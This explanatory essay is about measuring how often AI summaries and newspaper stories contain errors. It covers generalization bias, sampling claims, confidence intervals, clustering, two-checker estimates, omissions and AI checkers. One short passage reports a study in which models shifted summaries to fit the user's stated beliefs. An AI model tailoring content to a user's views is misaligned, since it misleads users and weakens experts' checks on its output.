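| Xu and colleagues | AI model | At least one unsupported claim | 7,491 overviews | 58% |
| Oumi | AI model | Wrong answer to the question | Overviews | 9% |
| Oumi | AI model | No support in cited passages | Claims | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI model | No support in cited pages | Cited statements | 43% |
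| Agnoli and colleagues | AI model with physicians' lists | Made a claim the list warned against | Overviews with such a warning | 22% |
| *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* | Two raters | Less than full marks for accuracy | 204 summaries | 18% and 21% |
| *AI Overviews in Academic Search* | Three raters | Not fully correct | 10 summaries | 50% |

Much of the spread comes from what is counted. The 11% and the 58% from Xu and colleagues describe the same overviews, as do Oumi's 9% and 33%. A journalist could truthfully report either that one Google summary in 11 gives the wrong answer or that most contain something their sources don't support.

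The EBU's figures also depend on which problems count. The figure is 81% with minor issues included, 45% without them, and 20% when only significant inaccuracies count. The 20% is the most useful of the three for the engineer, who wants to know whether claims are false, but like the newspaper figures, it isn't the share of claims that are false.

The EBU's journalists found inaccuracies, large or small, in 48% of answers, leaving quotations aside. People named in American newspaper stories in 2005 also found factual errors in 48% of the stories. The match doesn't show that the assistants of 2025 were as accurate as newspapers, because the two figures were measured differently. The newspaper figure includes misquotations and wrong headlines, which the AI figure leaves out. Newspaper sources could judge only the parts of a story they knew about, while the journalists could look up every claim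 in an answer. About a third of the sources never replied, and the stories and answers may have differed greatly in length.

Results from a single study are easier to compare because the same people apply the same standard to both texts. The prostate cancer raters may have been too strict or too lenient, but they had no obvious reason to be stricter with the original summaries than with ChatGPT's. Their finding that the AI versions were more accurate is therefore stronger evidence than either percentage alone. No study in the table gave the same journalists an unlabeled mix of AI answers and human-written news articles.

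## Can a summary be right overall and wrong in its details?

Most of the percentages so far include every text with an error, however small. In Maier's 61%, a story with one misspelled street name counts the same as a story that gets the whole event wrong. The EBU's journalists separated large problems from small ones, and found that 81% of answers had some problem and 45% had a large one. The newspaper researchers asked sources how serious each error was and how much they still trusted the paper.

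### Wrong details in a sound story

Sources in the American and Swiss surveys that Porlezza and colleagues compare rated each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The average factual error scored 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Misspellings were rated least serious, at 1.9 and 1.7. Wrong names in Swiss papers were rated most serious, but even they averaged only 3.6, below the middle of the scale.

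An average can hide a few serious errors. If sources rated five of every six errors at 2 and the sixth at 7, the average would still be about 2.8. But the same people went on trusting the newspapers, rating their credibility at an average of 5.1 out of 7 in the United States and 5.5 in Switzerland. Only 3% of the American sources and 1% of the Swiss sources said they would be reluctant to help the paper again. Some of this goodwill may be self-interest, because many of the sources were politicians, officials and business people who need the press. The credibility averages also include sources who had found no errors.

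Scientists were at least as forgiving of stories about their own work. *Science, Mass Media, and the Public* (Tichenor, 1971) describes a Minnesota study of 73 local newspaper articles, each quoting one scientist. Of these scientists, 94.5% called the article that quoted them "generally accurate", but only 58.9% said the same of science news in general.

Only 8.8% of the scientists in Tankard and Ryan's survey found no error in the story about their work. But a story can easily be "generally accurate" and still contain one of the survey's 42 categories of error.

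Chang asked 127 scientists in Taiwan to rate, from 1 to 5, the overall accuracy of a news story about their research and to say whether it contained any of six kinds of misinterpretation. Two coders had separately counted the story's factual errors and omissions. Scores were lower when the story drew a wrong inference about cause, stretched the findings too far, made too much of what was unusual, or left out how the research was done. Wrong author names and journal titles had no clear effect, but only about 6% of the stories (roughly eight of the 127) had such errors, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

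### Right details and a wrong picture

In March 2007, the news site Politico reported that John Edwards was about to suspend his campaign for the US presidency because his wife's cancer had returned. The cancer had returned, but Edwards announced at a press conference a few hours later that he was staying in the race (Farhi, 2012, *Mistaken Nation*). The reporter had relied on one source, who had talked about the illness with "authority and detail". A doctor checking the story from memory could have confirmed the diagnosis and missed the error in the headline.

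The newspaper surveys suggest that a wrong overall impression damages a story's credibility more than a wrong fact does. Porlezza and colleagues correlated the severity of the errors in a story with how credible its source found it. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that credibility falls by a fixed amount for each one-point rise in severity.

| Correlation with the story's credibility | United States | Switzerland |
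|---|---|---|
| Severity of factual errors | −0.463 | −0.393 |
| Severity of judgement errors | −0.615 | −0.493 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. By this measure, the severity of judgement errors accounts for 38% of the differences in credibility between American stories, and the severity of factual errors accounts for 21%. For Swiss stories, the figures are 24% and 15%.

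Some of this gap may come from the questionnaire. The same person rated a story's errors and its credibility, so an angry source could mark it down on both. Calling a story sensationalized is also nearly the same as having a low opinion of it, which isn't true of pointing out a wrong date.

Tichenor's study measured more directly whether readers came away with a wrong picture. The researchers showed the 73 articles to members of the public, asked them to recall the content, and had the scientist quoted in each article check their statements. On average, the scientists judged 64.5% of the statements to be accurate. For one article in five, they judged half or fewer to be accurate. Yet nearly all of these scientists had called the articles themselves generally accurate.

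Readers forget and misread things, so not all of the other 35.5% can be attributed to the articles. But readers' statements were right more often for articles based on press releases or journal papers (72%) than for those based on public meetings (56%). Readers also understood more when the writer had explained the scientific terms.

Experts can disagree about whether a summary's overall picture is wrong. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a blog post by a biomedical researcher, describes a scientist who had found that some gene variants inherited from Neanderthals help to make people early risers. He objected to headlines telling early risers to thank Neanderthals, because the variants explain only a small part of the differences between people. The headlines gave the right direction for the effect but left out its size. But the scientist had called his own talk "Are neanderthals keeping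 me up at night?", which gets the direction wrong. The blogger thinks the newspapers were more accurate than the scientist.

### AI summaries that widen the claim

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often AI models do this. Four older models each summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Six newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, and three of the ten models also summarized 100 full medical articles. The models wrote 4,900 summaries in all.

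Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion "generalized" if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared how many originals and how many summaries contained such a conclusion. The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts and some of the models.

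| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Warning the models against inaccuracies generally made the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

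Peters and Chin-Yee also had medical specialists' summaries of the full articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the specialists'.

Odds are easy to misread. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this result as "nearly five times more likely" and give a figure of 39 times for LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts. But 89% is less than four and a half times 20%. A reader who takes "39 times" to mean 39 times as often will correctly conclude that the model overgeneralizes but will greatly overestimate how much.

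The results also depend on the kind of paper. Outside medicine, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so summaries had little room to be broader. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 generalized conclusions to the medical set and only three to the non-medical set.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures looser wording, and doesn't show that the models exaggerated the evidence or misled readers. This criticism is fair in some cases. For example, one abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Few readers would understand the two differently.

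In other cases the change matters. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The drug, the disease and the age group are all correct, so checking those details would reveal no error. But the summary omits the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of any effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that was not in the trial's conclusion. The study's percentages mix cases like this one with changes of tense that hardly matter, so they probably overstate how often a reader would be misled.

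All ten models are now more than a year and a half old. Work from 2026 deals more with the causes than the rates. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and AI models interpret sentences like "parental warmth is protective". It raises the possibility that models overuse such sentences because they overestimate how credible they are. It also notes that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, often justified its ratings by citing related findings. If a model broadens a claim because other studies support it, the summary may be true but unfaithful to the paper.

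The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* describes models that removed hedges and strengthened causal claims in their summaries. The models also shifted their summaries to fit the user's beliefs. This is a particular problem for spot checks, because an expert who has told the model what she thinks may get a summary she is less likely to question.

Journalists overgeneralize too. The scientists in Chang's study said that 36% of the news stories about their research did this. The exaggeration often starts with the researchers. The University of Pennsylvania group examined 194,631 social science papers that had measured people at a single point in time, a design that usually can't establish a cause. On average, 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. A summary that faithfully repeats this language will give readers the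 wrong picture.

### Some slips in reports of the same surveys

People who write about newspaper accuracy also make mistakes. Because the correct figures are known, these mistakes can help show when a wrong detail matters. In this example, the main point is "more than half of newspaper stories contain an error."

Stray writes that the largest survey found errors in 59% of 4,800 stories, but his own table has the correct figures, 61% of 3,287. The 4,800 is the number of stories sent out, and the 59% may come from the project's wider sample. Porlezza and colleagues introduce Fred Berry's survey of three Californian papers but, in the next sentence, credit its result to Charles Brown, who had studied weeklies in Oklahoma.

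Farhi gets the percentage right but misreports the study's design. The researchers asked one person about each of 4,800 stories, but he writes that they asked 4,800 sources about 400 stories, which would be 12 people per story.

None of these changes the main point. Swapping two digits would have changed it, if Stray had written 16% instead of 61%. That mistake would be just as easy to make, and a checker would record it as one wrong number, the same as the 59%.

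A mistake that doesn't affect the main point can still overturn another conclusion. An English version of an article in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006) reports that 61% of American stories contained "factual inaccuracies", but that figure also includes judgement errors. The newspaper article compares the 61% with Charnley's 46% from 1936 and concludes that factual accuracy has got worse. The correct figure is 48%, a rise of two points that could easily be chance.

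| Slip | Do more than half of stories still contain an error? | What else would it change? |
|---|---|---|
| 59% instead of 61% | Yes | Whether this was the highest rate so far (Blankenburg had found 60%) |
| 4,800 stories instead of 3,287 | Yes | Whether missing replies could have biased the result |
| Brown instead of Berry | Yes | Whether weeklies made fewer errors than dailies |
| 12 sources per story instead of one | Yes | Whether the survey could tell strict checkers from bad stories |
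| "Factual" errors instead of all errors | Yes | Whether factual accuracy has declined |
| 16% instead of 61% (invented) | No | Nearly everything |

The second slip in Stray's sentence is more misleading than the first, though both look equally small. A reader who believes that sources checked all 4,800 stories won't think to consider the third of sources who never replied. If those people had found nothing wrong, the true error rate would be 42%, and the main point would be false.

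### Testing whether a detail matters

These cases suggest a simple test. If the conclusion still follows after correcting only the wrong detail, the error doesn't bear on that conclusion.

Whether an error matters depends on the conclusion being drawn from the summary, so the reader has to choose that conclusion first. The flood engineer's wrong date doesn't affect the explanation of why the bank failed. But if a farmer's insurance began on 13 March, the day between the true date and the wrong one, the date determines whether he gets paid.

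In some texts, such as obituaries, the details are the main point. An obituary that gives the wrong date for a memorial service can cause a reader to miss it, even if everything else is accurate. The *Chicago Tribune* tracked its own errors, and On the Media's *Newspaper Errors* (2002) reports that in one year about two thirds of the errors in the paper's obituaries concerned the names of the dead or their survivors, or the date or time of the memorial service.

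The test for an omission is whether restoring the missing detail changes what a reader would conclude. If the sentence about dulaglutide included "over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo", a doctor could no longer conclude that the drug is proven as a long-term treatment. Adding the year of publication to a news story about research usually changes nothing.

Errors that are harmless individually can together make a conclusion wrong, so the reader should correct them all before judging it. Suppose a summary says that 52 of a village's 100 homes flooded and concludes that most of the village was under water, when in fact 51 of 103 homes flooded. Correcting either number alone still leaves a majority, but correcting both leaves 49.5%.

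### When is a harmless error still informative?

A minor error can still reveal how a summary was produced. In an AI summary of Maier's paper, the statement that he found errors in "59% of 4,800 stories" would be a small mistake, since the correct figure is 61%. But the combination of 59% and 4,800 appears in Stray's post. The model would probably have drawn on that post, or on something that copied it, and its other statements about the paper might be second-hand too.

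Farhi describes how many news organizations repeated a hoax message that Hurricane Sandy had flooded the New York Stock Exchange. None of them had checked where it came from.

We can infer much less from other slips. Tichenor writes that "all except two" of the 73 scientists called their articles generally accurate, but his table gives 94.5%, which is all except four. Either way, nearly all of them did. The mistake suggests that nobody compared the text with the table, which is a reason to check his other figures against his tables, but not to doubt that the survey took place.

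A small error is stronger evidence that an AI system didn't use the source text if that error is much more common without the text. Suppose that a system fails to find the inquiry report for 5% of requests and writes those summaries from memory. It gets the date of the collapse wrong in half of the summaries it writes from memory and in 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 summaries, the date is wrong in 25 of the 50 written from memory and in 19 of the 950 written with the report. A wrong date therefore raises the chance that the system never had the report from 5% to about 57%. If misspellings are equally common with and without the report, a misspelling leaves the chance at 5%.

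There is some evidence that small errors and larger ones occur together. Among the five Swiss newspapers, those that made fewer factual errors also made less serious ones. Five papers are too few to prove much, but the result fits the American finding that factual and judgement errors tend to occur in the same stories. Tom Rosenstiel, who directed the Project for Excellence in Journalism, told On the Media that readers take small mistakes as a sign that journalists are "slipshod in general".

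Experts can read too much into a small error. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* argues that people enjoy catching journalists out, and treat a small mistake as proof that the writer misunderstands the whole field. Experts can guard against this by looking for evidence of where the error came from before judging the rest of the text.

The engineer can do this with the report open. If the summary contains several details that appear only in the report, the model almost certainly had the text, and the wrong date is probably a copying error. One of those details is the wrong year the report gives for the county's inspection. The model is unlikely to have made the same mistake by itself, so finding that year in the summary is good evidence that the model used the report.

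## How many details should be checked, and which ones?

The flood engineer judged the five claims she happened to know about and found two errors. Even if she had drawn those five at random from the summary's 20 claims, her result would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 14 errors among the other 15. She needs to check more claims and choose them regardless of what she knows.

Experts notice errors mostly on familiar topics, and names and numbers are the easiest claims to compare with memory. In the TikTok study, these were also the claims that the AI tools mostly got right. If half the claims in a set of summaries are names and numbers, and 5% of those and 15% of the rest are wrong, the overall error rate is 10%. But an expert who can judge six names or numbers for every claim of another kind will find a rate of about 6%, even if she judges them all correctly.

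Her verdicts won't all be right, because people often overlook errors they have the knowledge to catch. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes an experiment in which Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The participants knew that the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions might be distorted, but on four questions of this type they answered as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time. A wrong name in an AI summary can be as plausible as "Moses" was in that question.

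Striking mistakes are easier to spot, but a checker who finds one may stop looking too early. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a similar problem in radiology, where finding one abnormality can keep an expert from finding others. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

Readers also seldom record which claims were right. Suppose the engineer remembers four errors from ten summaries. The error rate per claim is 2% if she judged 200 claims and 40% if she judged ten.

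### Drawing a random sample

Suppose the engineer's office has used one AI tool to summarize several hundred reports. She draws ten summaries at random, and each contains 20 claims.

She starts by listing the claims, splitting any sentence that contains more than one. Software can help. In a manual check of 500 claims that software had extracted from investment memos, 96% began and ended in the right place (*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, 2026). But software can skip claims, as it did with about one fact in six in Google's AI Overviews, so she compares the list with the summary.

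She then sorts each summary's claims into two groups, one for names, numbers, dates and places, and the other for causes, attributions and conclusions. In this example, each group has ten claims. A random number generator picks two from each group, which gives four claims per summary and 40 in all. This method, called stratified sampling, prevents a draw that consists almost entirely of dates. She can't swap a chosen claim for one that is easier to check.

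The reviewer writes down what will count as an error before checking anything, because the definition can greatly change the result. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI products that write up medical consultations, the share of notes with a flagged problem ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the review standard.

She also decides in advance to check all 40 claims. If she instead stopped at her first error and divided one by the number of claims checked, her estimated error rate would average 26% when the true rate was 10%. Ordinary margins of error don't account for stopping when the result looks interesting. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a method that does, but checking a fixed number is simpler.

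Finally, she looks up every chosen claim in the report, including those she feels sure about, and records all the results. She finds 36 correct claims and these four errors:

| Summary | AI summary | Report | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Heavy rain caused the slip | Rain may have contributed | Cause |
| 3 | The water company approved the design | The county approved it | Attribution |
| 6 | Repairs took 14 weeks | 40 weeks | Number |
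| 9 | The panel recommended a pumping station | It recommended studying one | Conclusion |

One of the 20 names and numbers is wrong (5%), and so are three of the 20 other claims (15%). With so few claims, that difference could easily be chance. Because the two groups are equally large, the overall error rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. If causes, attributions and conclusions had made up only a quarter of the claims, she would have to weight the two rates by group size: 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 5% = 7.5%.

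When groups differ greatly in size, checking more claims from the larger ones usually works better. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated checks of GPT-5.5's exam answers, which they grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. The model's confidence was often misleading, but this didn't bias the result because the researchers used it only to form the groups.

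### Claims that are too important to leave to chance

A random sample is good for estimating an error rate but poor for finding a particular error. If a decision depends on who was responsible for maintaining the bank, the engineer should check that claim even if it isn't in the random sample. She should tally such claims separately, because they may be wrong more or less often than the rest.

Huang and colleagues had specialists check 40 claims per research report, chosen for their importance and risk of error. This focuses the checking where mistakes do the most harm, but the error rate among such claims isn't the rate for the whole report. The investment memo study separated the 22 records that a screen had flagged for closer inspection from another 120 drawn at random from the rest, because pooling them would have overstated the error rate.

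*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead aims to limit the share of errors that escape review while reviewing as little as possible. It relies on a score for how trustworthy each AI decision seems. Users need something like this to get a safe summary, and the random sample to find out how good the tool is.

If errors are common or harmful enough, someone should check every detail rather than a sample. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures in drafts written by another AI. It was told that looking up a line would take three minutes and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Under those assumptions, checking every line saved time on average once the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In nearly every review, the AI checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two close to that rate. In all 20 reviews where it looked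 up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them.

### How much can 40 claims show?

The engineer's 10% could be far from the tool's true error rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of claims found wrong and *n* is the number checked. For the engineer's check, it gives a range of about 1% to 19%.

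That formula works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 items, its 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. If the checker finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if she had proved the tool perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

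(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 4 errors in 40 claims, Wilson's interval runs from about 4% to 23%.

Even this is too narrow if the engineer wants to know about all the summaries her office has, because errors cluster, and four claims from one summary therefore tell her less than four claims from four summaries. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size:

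*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per summary, and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same summary. *ρ* is 0 if claims in the same summary are no more likely to be wrong together than claims in different summaries, and 1 if the claims in each summary are either all correct or all wrong. With *ρ* = 0.2, her 40 claims give as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 25 independent ones. Using 25 in Wilson's formula widens the interval to about 3% to 28%.

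The table shows how this interval shrinks with more checking, always with 10% of claims wrong and four claims per summary.

| Claims checked | Wrong | 95% interval if errors are independent | 95% interval if *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3% to 30% | 2% to 37% |
| 40 | 4 | 4% to 23% | 3% to 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% | 5% to 20% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% | 7% to 14% |

Checking forty claims is enough to show that the tool is neither nearly perfect nor mostly wrong, but not to distinguish it from a competitor with a 15% error rate.

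The value of 0.2 for *ρ* is an assumption. Xu and colleagues' figures for Google's AI Overviews imply a *ρ* of about 0.13, if every overview had the average 13 claims and error rates followed a beta distribution (a standard choice for rates that vary). So 0.2 is a little cautious for that product.

The engineer can't measure *ρ* well from ten summaries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that corrects for clustering using only the sample. With her four errors, two of them in one summary, it gives an effective sample of 33 claims. The effective sample would have been 60 claims if the four errors had been in four different summaries, and 10 if they had all been in one.

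Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the alternative of taking *ρ* from earlier data. The test used school maths questions made from templates, so questions from the same template differed only in their names and numbers. When 100 questions came from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Intervals based on how results varied among the ten templates contained it 85% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a *ρ* estimated from other questions contained it between 93% and 98% of the time.

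Spreading the same number of checks over more summaries gives much more information. With *ρ* = 0.2, checking one claim from each of 40 summaries is equivalent to 40 independent checks, while checking all 20 claims from each of two summaries is equivalent to only about eight. But opening a new report takes longer than looking up another claim in one already open, so four claims per summary is a reasonable compromise.

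If the engineer cares only about these ten summaries, she doesn't need the clustering correction, because she sampled claims from each one. The interval of 4% to 23% is then slightly too wide, since she has checked a fifth of their claims.

A reviewer who checks only some of the claims can't certify any single summary. If a 20-claim summary has two errors, a check of four random claims will miss both 63% of the time. Using simulated texts, *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found that a partial check is least informative when a long text contains only a few errors. It recommends checking more claims in longer texts, or limiting the length.

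### What if the checker finds no errors?

If a tool gets a share *e* of its claims wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 20 claims, this chance is 5% when *e* is about 14%. So after 20 correct claims in a row, the engineer can't rule out with 95% confidence an error rate of nearly 14%.

If a checker finds no errors in *n* claims, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*. For 20 claims, that is 15%. The approximation becomes more accurate as the sample grows. By the exact calculation, a checker needs 59 claims without an error to get the limit below 5%.

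That assumes a checker who never misses one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that if the checker misses half of the errors, the number rises from 59 to 119. (The paper also gives 99 and 199 for a limit of 2.5%, but these are too low. The same formula gives 119 and 239.)

Finding no errors is also weaker evidence when the items checked are related. In *VeRA* (2026), experts found no errors in 209 generated maths problems, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4%. But some of the problems got their answers from the same program, so one mistake in it could affect several problems. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the limit to 2.0%.

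### Using two checkers to estimate what both missed

Two people who check the same claims separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method comes from biology. In 1896, Petersen used the share of marked fish that were caught again to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

Suppose the engineer and a colleague each read all ten summaries. She finds 12 errors, he finds 10, and six are on both lists. He finds half of her 12, so he probably catches about half of all errors. If his 10 are half of the total, there are 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common, which here gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they find 16 different errors, which leaves about four undiscovered.

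The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) gives an improved formula, which puts the number of missed errors at 5.8, with a standard deviation of 5.3, for a total of about 22. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two people looking for faults in software and found that Douglas Chapman's version of the formula worked best. Here that version is (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or about 19 errors in all. The estimates of the total range from 19 to 22, and the true number could easily be outside that range.

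A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for everyone to notice. If the summaries also contain ten dropped qualifiers that neither engineer would catch, the true total is 30, but the formula still gives 20. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst in this situation. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared such estimates with real counts of software defects and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

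The estimate can also be too high if one checker focuses on numbers and the other on quotations, because their lists will share few errors. The checkers must also agree on when two marks refer to the same error, and this decision made a large difference in *Real-World Summarization*. If the two engineers accepted only three of their six matches, the estimate would double to 40.

### A separate search for omissions

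None of this sampling will find omissions. For those, the checker has to start from the source text.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked 450 AI notes on simulated doctor's appointments. Two clinicians compared every sentence of each note with the transcript. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

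| | Sentences checked | Problems | Could change diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note against transcript | 12,999 | 191 unsupported sentences (1.5%) | 84 |
| Transcript against note | 49,590 | 1,712 omitted sentences (3.5%) | 286 |

Someone who checked only the notes would have found about a tenth of the problems and less than a quarter of the serious ones. The two percentages can't be added because one is a share of the note and the other is a share of the transcript.

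Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found a similar pattern in seven commercial products that summarized eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 84% of the errors. Doctors rated 5% of the omissions and 19% of the invented statements as severe, but omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the severe errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts also reported missing information more often than invented information.

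The engineer can measure omissions with her lists of five essential points. She draws up one list for each report from its conclusions and a few random pages. If nine of the 50 points are missing from the ten summaries, the omission rate is 18%. She reports this rate next to the 10% without combining them.

### Can an AI checker do part of the work?

An AI checker could compare all 200 claims with the reports in minutes. But its mistakes would distort the error rate, so the engineer needs the results of her own checks to correct that rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to do this.

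One method, called prediction-powered inference, subtracts the checker's average mistake from its estimate of the error rate. Suppose the AI checker marks 30 of the 200 claims as wrong (15%). Among the 40 claims the engineer checked herself, it marked seven (17.5%) and she found four errors (10%). It overstated the rate by 7.5 percentage points there, so she subtracts 7.5 from 15 and gets 7.5%.

The other method uses the share of wrong claims the AI checker catches, *c*, and the share of correct claims it wrongly marks, *f*. If the checker marks a share *q* of all claims, the error rate is (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). With *q* = 15%, *c* = 80% and *f* = 6%, the error rate is 12%. But if *f* is really 10%, the error rate is 7%. Someone has to check many correct claims by hand to know which value of *f* is right.

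Using one AI to check another's answers can take more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions, which made 56 pairs. An AI judge would have reduced the number of answers people had to check in only six pairs, and in none on a harder test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored nearly as well.

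Comparing a claim with a document is easier than judging an exam answer, so AI checkers may be more useful for summaries. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all the verdicts of the checker that Xu and colleagues used. In the investment memo study, people reviewed 200 claims that software had marked as false and confirmed that 94% were false. But in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), fewer than half of the claims that an AI checker rejected were wrong, and automatic corrections introduced a third of the errors that remained.

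An AI checker is safer for finding errors than for counting them. The engineer can look up every claim it marks and keep the real errors. To learn what it misses, she also has to check a random sample of the claims it passed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. By the rule of three, if about 210 random sentences from the other 70,000 contain nothing relevant, the relevant sentences the software missed probably make up less than 1% of the whole collection.

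### Checking a few every day

Stray proposed that newsrooms sample their own stories continuously. One person would check two random stories a day, either by asking the sources or by having a reporter who hadn't worked on the story verify it. The newsroom would publish a graph showing both its estimated error rate and the number of errors it had corrected. The gap between the two lines would show how many errors went uncorrected.

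Stray calculates that checking 60 of 1,000 stories a month gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If half the stories contain errors, the correct margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) × √(940 / 999), or about 12 points. The last term slightly reduces the margin because the sample includes 6% of all the stories. For three months of data, Stray gives 6 points, but the correct margin is about 7. Both of his figures are correct for 90% confidence.

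In Stray's invented example, a newsroom's error rate falls from about 50% to 35% over a year, which he calls statistically significant. If the newsroom compares only one month at each end, the margin for the difference is about 17 points, so the fall could be chance. Comparing three months at each end reduces the margin to about 10 points and makes the improvement clear.

The engineer's office could do the same with AI summaries. Checking two claims a day would cover about 40 in a working month, and taking each claim from a different summary would avoid any loss of precision from clustering. She would have to start a new count whenever the company behind the tool replaced its model.

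## Do errors in an expert's own field predict errors in other fields?

In the engineer's random sample, 10% of her AI tool's claims were wrong, but all ten reports were about engineering. She also uses the tool to summarize tax rulings, where she can't tell right claims from wrong ones. People argued about the same problem with newspapers long before AI summaries existed.

### Crichton's argument

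Crichton (2002) gave the best-known version of the argument in a talk about speculation in the media. A reader sees a newspaper story on a subject they know well and finds that the journalist has understood neither the facts nor the issues. Some of these stories reverse cause and effect, which Crichton called "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader then turns the page and believes the foreign news. Crichton named this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and he admitted using a famous name to make the idea seem more important.

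He concluded that the rest of the paper is almost certainly not worth reading, and that only amnesia can explain why people read it. In ordinary life, he said, we soon stop believing someone who keeps lying to us. He cited a legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which he translated as "untruthful in one part, untruthful in all". He offered no data, and had told the audience at the start that, in keeping with his subject, he would give them only "bald assertions".

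The comparison with lying is weak. A witness who lies about one thing probably has a motive to lie about others, but a reporter who misunderstands physics may still understand an election.

Crichton's inference holds only if a newspaper covers all its subjects in much the same way. This is partly true, because the same editors, deadlines and standards apply throughout the paper. But different reporters write the science and the foreign news, and some subjects are harder to report. In the San Jose survey, the share of stories in which sources found errors was about twice as high for general news as for specialist stories, a wider gap than the 2005 American survey found between any two of its 14 papers. The two surveys counted different errors, and some of the San Jose groups were small, but the figures suggest that the subject can affect the error rate at least as much as the newspaper does.

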